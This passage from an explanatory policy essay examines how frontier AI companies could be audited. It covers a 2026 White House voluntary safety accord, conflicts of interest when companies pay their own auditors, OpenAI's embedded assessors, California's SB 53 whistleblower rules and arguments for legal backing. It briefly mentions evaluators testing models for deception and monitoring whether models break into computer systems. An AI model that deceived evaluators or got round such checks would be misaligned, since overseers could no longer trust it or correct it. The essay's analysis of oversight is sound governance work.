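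Banks usually audit their highest-risk areas once a year. The leading AI companies released a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures the paper cites, so a company on that schedule would release about three models between annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but safety staff would spend a lot of time answering the auditors' questions. A narrower, rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. Software can check records continuously, but someone would also have to audit the software.

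The last choice is what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share, but they show only what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show what employees do. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most dangerous to share because a thief could use them to run the model. A company can limit the danger by having auditors work on its premises for a fixed period. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, limited access to the private reasoning of two models. If auditors can't see technical evidence, they should state that their assurance is limited.

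These are reasoned judgements, because the paper doesn't test any of the designs. It also can't show how much authority an audit report would have. Credit Suisse's auditors reported more than a thousand open breaches five months before Archegos defaulted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promised to do the following:

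- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems
- give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work and that staff fix any faults
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls
- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people

This is close to the bank model, but the internal team has to make sure both that faults get fixed and that the controls work, so it may end up approving its own repairs. Internal auditors in a bank would leave the repairs to someone else.

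In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

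The order of these dates is awkward because each company will choose its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against. The board committee may meet on the day the standards take effect, when there will be little compliance to review. Early meetings can still be useful because directors can ask for the list of what the auditor won't examine.

The pledges are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledge in the text that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Writing for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono welcomes the accord as a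 path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the signatories didn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could review controls it had helped to design. Desai is right about these omissions, though she runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

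Financial auditing has the same problem. As SEC commissioners, Lee and Crenshaw called the conflict "obvious and inherent" when a company pays its own auditor. They added that the four biggest accounting firms earn almost two-thirds of their revenue from consulting, tax and other services, so an auditor who upsets a client may lose much more than the audit fee. American law reduces the conflict by having independent directors hire the auditor, banning many side services and letting a public body inspect the audits.

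An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system at some of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. This made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less.

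The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive. But AI companies could copy the method by paying into a fund and letting a body they don't control assign each of them an auditor from an approved list.

The list would be short and disputed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, and that people move between them and the AI companies.

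*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes gaps in the forum's 19-page standard on independence. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company while assessing it, but not whether they used to work there or hope to. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. The answer on the form was still "No", which was correct. Scientific journals commonly ask about ties over several years, four in one case Bak-Coleman cites.

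He also argues that the standard can't deal with the fear of losing access. Even an unpaid evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Beim's examiners were in a similar position, except that they could return to the bank whether or not it wanted them. A tie to the industry doesn't prove that a report is wrong, and METR's November report raised public alarm about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research.

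### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators who work inside the company should be able to see more than those who receive a finished report. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later the company named four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors".

The access is narrower than he promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal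 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to give the assessors more access over time. The assessors can ask to speak to more people, and they see some internal models and training processes. An OpenAI manager described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools.

A company has to protect its secrets, and a limited trial is a sensible start, but the rule on conversations is harder to defend. At Danske Bank, the useful warning came from a trader whom no auditor would have thought to list. Employees are less likely to start a conversation if they know the company will hear about it, especially a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been its contact with METR. OpenAI could keep a record of such conversations for the board committee instead of the managers concerned.

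Conflicts can also arise between rivals. Goodfire, another of the four, studies how models work internally. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but wouldn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

### A standards body and a government testing centre

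Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea grew out of a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He proposed an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

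The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, the SEC oversees FINRA's rules, and a broker it expels loses that business. An AI company, by contrast, could leave a private standards body and keep selling its models. The body could still be useful by writing shared tests, since no company would then define its own measure of risk alone. But its three founders would need to give up control of the tests, or they would be setting the limits for themselves and for smaller rivals.

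Elon Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and, like the firms that disputed JPMorgan's prices, a reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find.

The US government has an AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026). Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

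The centre could use both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, his successor left after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Bank examiners would recognise most of these problems, but they at least have a legal right to enter the bank. Publishing the reports again would be the cheapest fix, and readers can't tell whether a report has been softened unless they can see it.

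### California's SB 53

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but they must disclose evidence about those practices, and public bodies can check that evidence.

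SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Violating the framework can therefore be illegal. This fixes the problem that defeated Segarra's complaint, which concerned guidance without legal force. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

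The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine costs such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The corresponding EU fines can reach 3% of revenue.

The act's whistleblower rules may matter more. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

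If a company punishes an employee who reported wrongdoing and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report. That demanding standard would make a vague explanation, such as a loss of trust, hard to defend. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

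The act may not cover an engineer on a product team who notices something dangerous, though California's general whistleblower law might help if she reports a crime or a broken regulation. Nor does the act cover reports to a newspaper or to a private evaluator such as METR. Its legal threshold is also hard to meet when the signs of trouble are early. OpenAI ignored concerns that staff raised about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises. A worried employee at that stage might have struggled to show a danger to 50 lives.

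### Legal force, knowledge and speed

Many critics of the accord think that independent checkers inside a company can't last unless the law supports them. Under a voluntary arrangement, the people being restrained can narrow an assessor's access or rewrite a framework when it becomes expensive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She thinks companies should have to fix the faults that testers find and tell relevant outsiders about failed checks. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre at Harvard, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the harm.

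Legal requirements help most when they make leaders bear the consequences of weak oversight, as the OCC's condition on TD Bank's dividends does. No risk officer could have persuaded the executives to accept that condition. A law can also help oversight staff before anything goes wrong, because they can tell their managers that a release would be illegal, not just unwise.

The case against relying on outside checks starts with outsiders' lack of knowledge. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes the problem worse. If a regulator took a year to approve a test, every new model might pass it by the time companies were required to run it. Many bank supervisors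 also had legal powers and didn't use them, or used them years too late.

This is a good argument against having regulators write the tests or decide every release. It is much weaker against rules on who appoints the auditor, who can dismiss the head of safety, what records the company must keep and whom employees may speak to. A regulator can check these arrangements without understanding the model. The arrangements also change slowly, which is why Gomez and colleagues found that governance audits stay current longest and disrupt the company least. The technical testing could stay with company staff and specialist evaluators, who would have a legal right to see the evidence and report what they found.

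OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. It would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators, Rubio-Licht reported in September, but it had not become law by early December. If it did, an evaluator who published an unwelcome report would depend less on the company's goodwill to be invited back, provided that the company couldn't replace her with someone more lenient.
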